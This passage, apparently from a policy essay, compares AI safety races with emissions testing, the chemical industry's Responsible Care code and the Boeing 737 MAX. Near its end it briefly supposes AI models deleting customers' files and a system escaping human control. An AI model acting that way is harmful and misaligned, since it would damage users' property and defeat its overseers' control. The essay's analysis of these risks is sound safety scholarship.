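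An AI evaluator that a developer chooses and pays is in a similar position, and arguably a worse one. A garage has many customers and can afford to lose one, but an evaluator with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The New York results suggest that more competition among evaluators would make them more lenient, and new firms looking for their first contract might be the most lenient. This supports Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random and strengthens the concern about private certifiers under SB 813.

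The analogy has limits. A car owner wants only the certificate, while a developer may want to know whether its model could break into other companies' systems, because the developer could suffer if it did. Developers also have reputations to protect, unlike car owners. But evaluating an AI model takes far more judgment than reading a car's error codes, so a lenient evaluator could skew the result more easily and would be less likely to be caught.

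Competition can also discourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved did worse in the market afterward, but the effect was significant only for those with strong competitors. The two findings are consistent if customers punish misconduct they dislike and reward the kind they want. Businesses that buy AI probably dislike a model that deletes their files, but they have less reason to care whether its developer skipped a test for dangers that would mostly affect other people.

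### A code without sanctions

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

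King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain why the programme was a good test of voluntary standards. It had about 180 member companies and more than 100 recommended practices, but it did not require any particular results. A company could meet the duty to reduce waste by replacing a dangerous solvent or by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, with no requirement for an outside check. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

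Members reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), which describes Lenox's sample of 1,500 companies. King and Lenox conclude that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties.

The gap may exist because companies with poor records joined to improve their image, or because members made less effort once they had the association's name to protect them. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants to try to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. It found no reduction in pollution at members' plants compared with similar plants outside the programme.

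The results for accidents are different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in the voluntary code improved safety. Companies that chose to join may have differed from those that didn't, so they used pressure from regulators over pollution to isolate the effect of membership. This pressure made companies more likely to join but, they assume, had no other effect on accidents. That assumption is questionable, because a company under pressure over pollution might also repair its equipment. If the finding is right, a voluntary code works better when failure hurts the company. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, whereas much of the harm from steady pollution falls on the neighbours.

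In 2005 the programme made outside certification compulsory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data from 1,136 facilities, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study may have missed a modest benefit. Still, an outside auditor can have only a limited effect if the code specifies procedures and leaves each company to set its own goals.

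Responsible Care may even have weakened one of the chemical industry's reasons to be careful. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one company did more harm to the others after a major crisis, but that this harm was smaller after the industry set up Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues say this kind of shared downside helps companies cooperate. A programme that protects every member's reputation without making the members safer reduces that shared downside.

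The White House Accord resembles Responsible Care after 2005, with outside auditors but no penalties. Having six signatories instead of 180 should help, because they can watch each other more closely and each has more to lose if the group fails. Andrew King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the programmes that work are backed by outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, and usually have impartial checks. The American nuclear industry's inspection body had both. It twice gave its findings on a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

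### Certified and still in a hurry

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that competes hard without compromising safety. Will Hunt's 2020 report for the University of California, Berkeley, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, found no race to the bottom in the industry's use of AI. Manufacturers were adopting AI slowly wherever a failure could bring down an aircraft. Common certification explains much of this caution, since no manufacturer can sell an airliner until regulators approve it. But regulators also had no settled way to certify software that learns from data, so companies had little to gain by hurrying.

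The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder test. In December 2010, Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing, including 100 of an updated 737 that Boeing had not yet decided to build. Boeing launched the MAX a few weeks later.

Boeing couldn't legally skip certification, but it had strong reasons to keep the MAX as close as possible to the earlier 737. An updated design needs less approval than a new one, and airlines would save money if their pilots didn't need simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it.

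The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing left this software, which relied on a single sensor, out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to put cost and schedule ahead of safety.

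Airbus and Boeing competed under similar safety rules, and each could be confident that the other would have to certify its aircraft. Boeing still rushed, because the rules left it a lawful way to save time. It also kept information from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Prosecutors found that two of its pilots had misled the agency about when the new software could act. Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf did much of the detailed checking, and they depended on Boeing for their careers.

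Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, mostly as compensation to airlines and the victims' families. The prospect of such losses didn't prevent the mistake, perhaps because the managers who set the schedule didn't think a crash was likely.

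Certification is still useful. Flying remained extremely safe by historical standards, and the rules let authorities ground every MAX within days of the second crash. But the case weakens the claim that a minimum standard removes the reason to hurry. The closest parallel in AI is a developer that presents a much more capable model as a small update so it can reuse earlier safety tests.

### How the cases compare

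| Case | Could outsiders judge quality or safety? | Strongest penalty for poor work | Who did the checking? | Reward for being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, from standard scores | None in law; a better structure may replace it | The archive's software | Modest |
| Human genome | Mostly, once the data were public | Loss of scientific credit | Other scientists | Large for Celera; prestige for the public project |
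| Vehicle emissions tests | Only through audits | Loss of licence | Garages chosen by the car owner | None; the prize is repeat business |
| Responsible Care | Partly, from pollution and accident records | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | The members, then outside certifiers from 2005 | None that the studies measured |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Not before the crashes | Grounding and prosecution | The regulator and Boeing employees acting for it | Large, since airlines keep a fleet for decades |

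Making quality visible wasn't enough on its own to prevent haste. Protein structures have the clearest quality scores of the five cases, but scientists still rushed because their careers depend more on being first than on the score. Publishing AI safety test results could have the same weakness unless customers, investors or regulators act on them.

Strong penalties also failed when inspectors depended on the company they were checking, as with Boeing and the New York garages, which both had a great deal to lose if caught. Li and colleagues detected little improvement in chemical safety from outside certifiers who had no real penalties to back them. An AI standards body would probably need both independence and the power to punish, though five such different cases can't prove it. Of the changes described here, only the tighter rule for newer cars improved results without changing the testers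 or the penalties.

Haste doesn't require a large reward for finishing first. Garages that tested car exhaust weren't racing to be first, and scientists working on protein structures competed over a fifth of their citations. Frontier developers believe they are competing for far more, so the pressure on them should be stronger. The safety of their models is also harder to judge than a protein structure or a car's exhaust, because nobody has agreed on what score would make a model safe.

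None of the five cases involves a harm that could wipe out the rewards for the whole industry. Bhopal killed thousands of people, but other chemical companies stayed in business. Airbus kept selling aircraft while Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded. An AI catastrophe might leave no winner. That could make developers more careful than Boeing was, unless each expected a rival to cause the catastrophe anyway.

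The other industries also had time to correct their mistakes. Researchers replaced poor protein structures with better ones after an average of 3.1 years, and Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. Boeing redesigned the MAX's software after the second crash. Developers can also repair an unreliable chatbot, but they might not be able to repair a system that had escaped human control.
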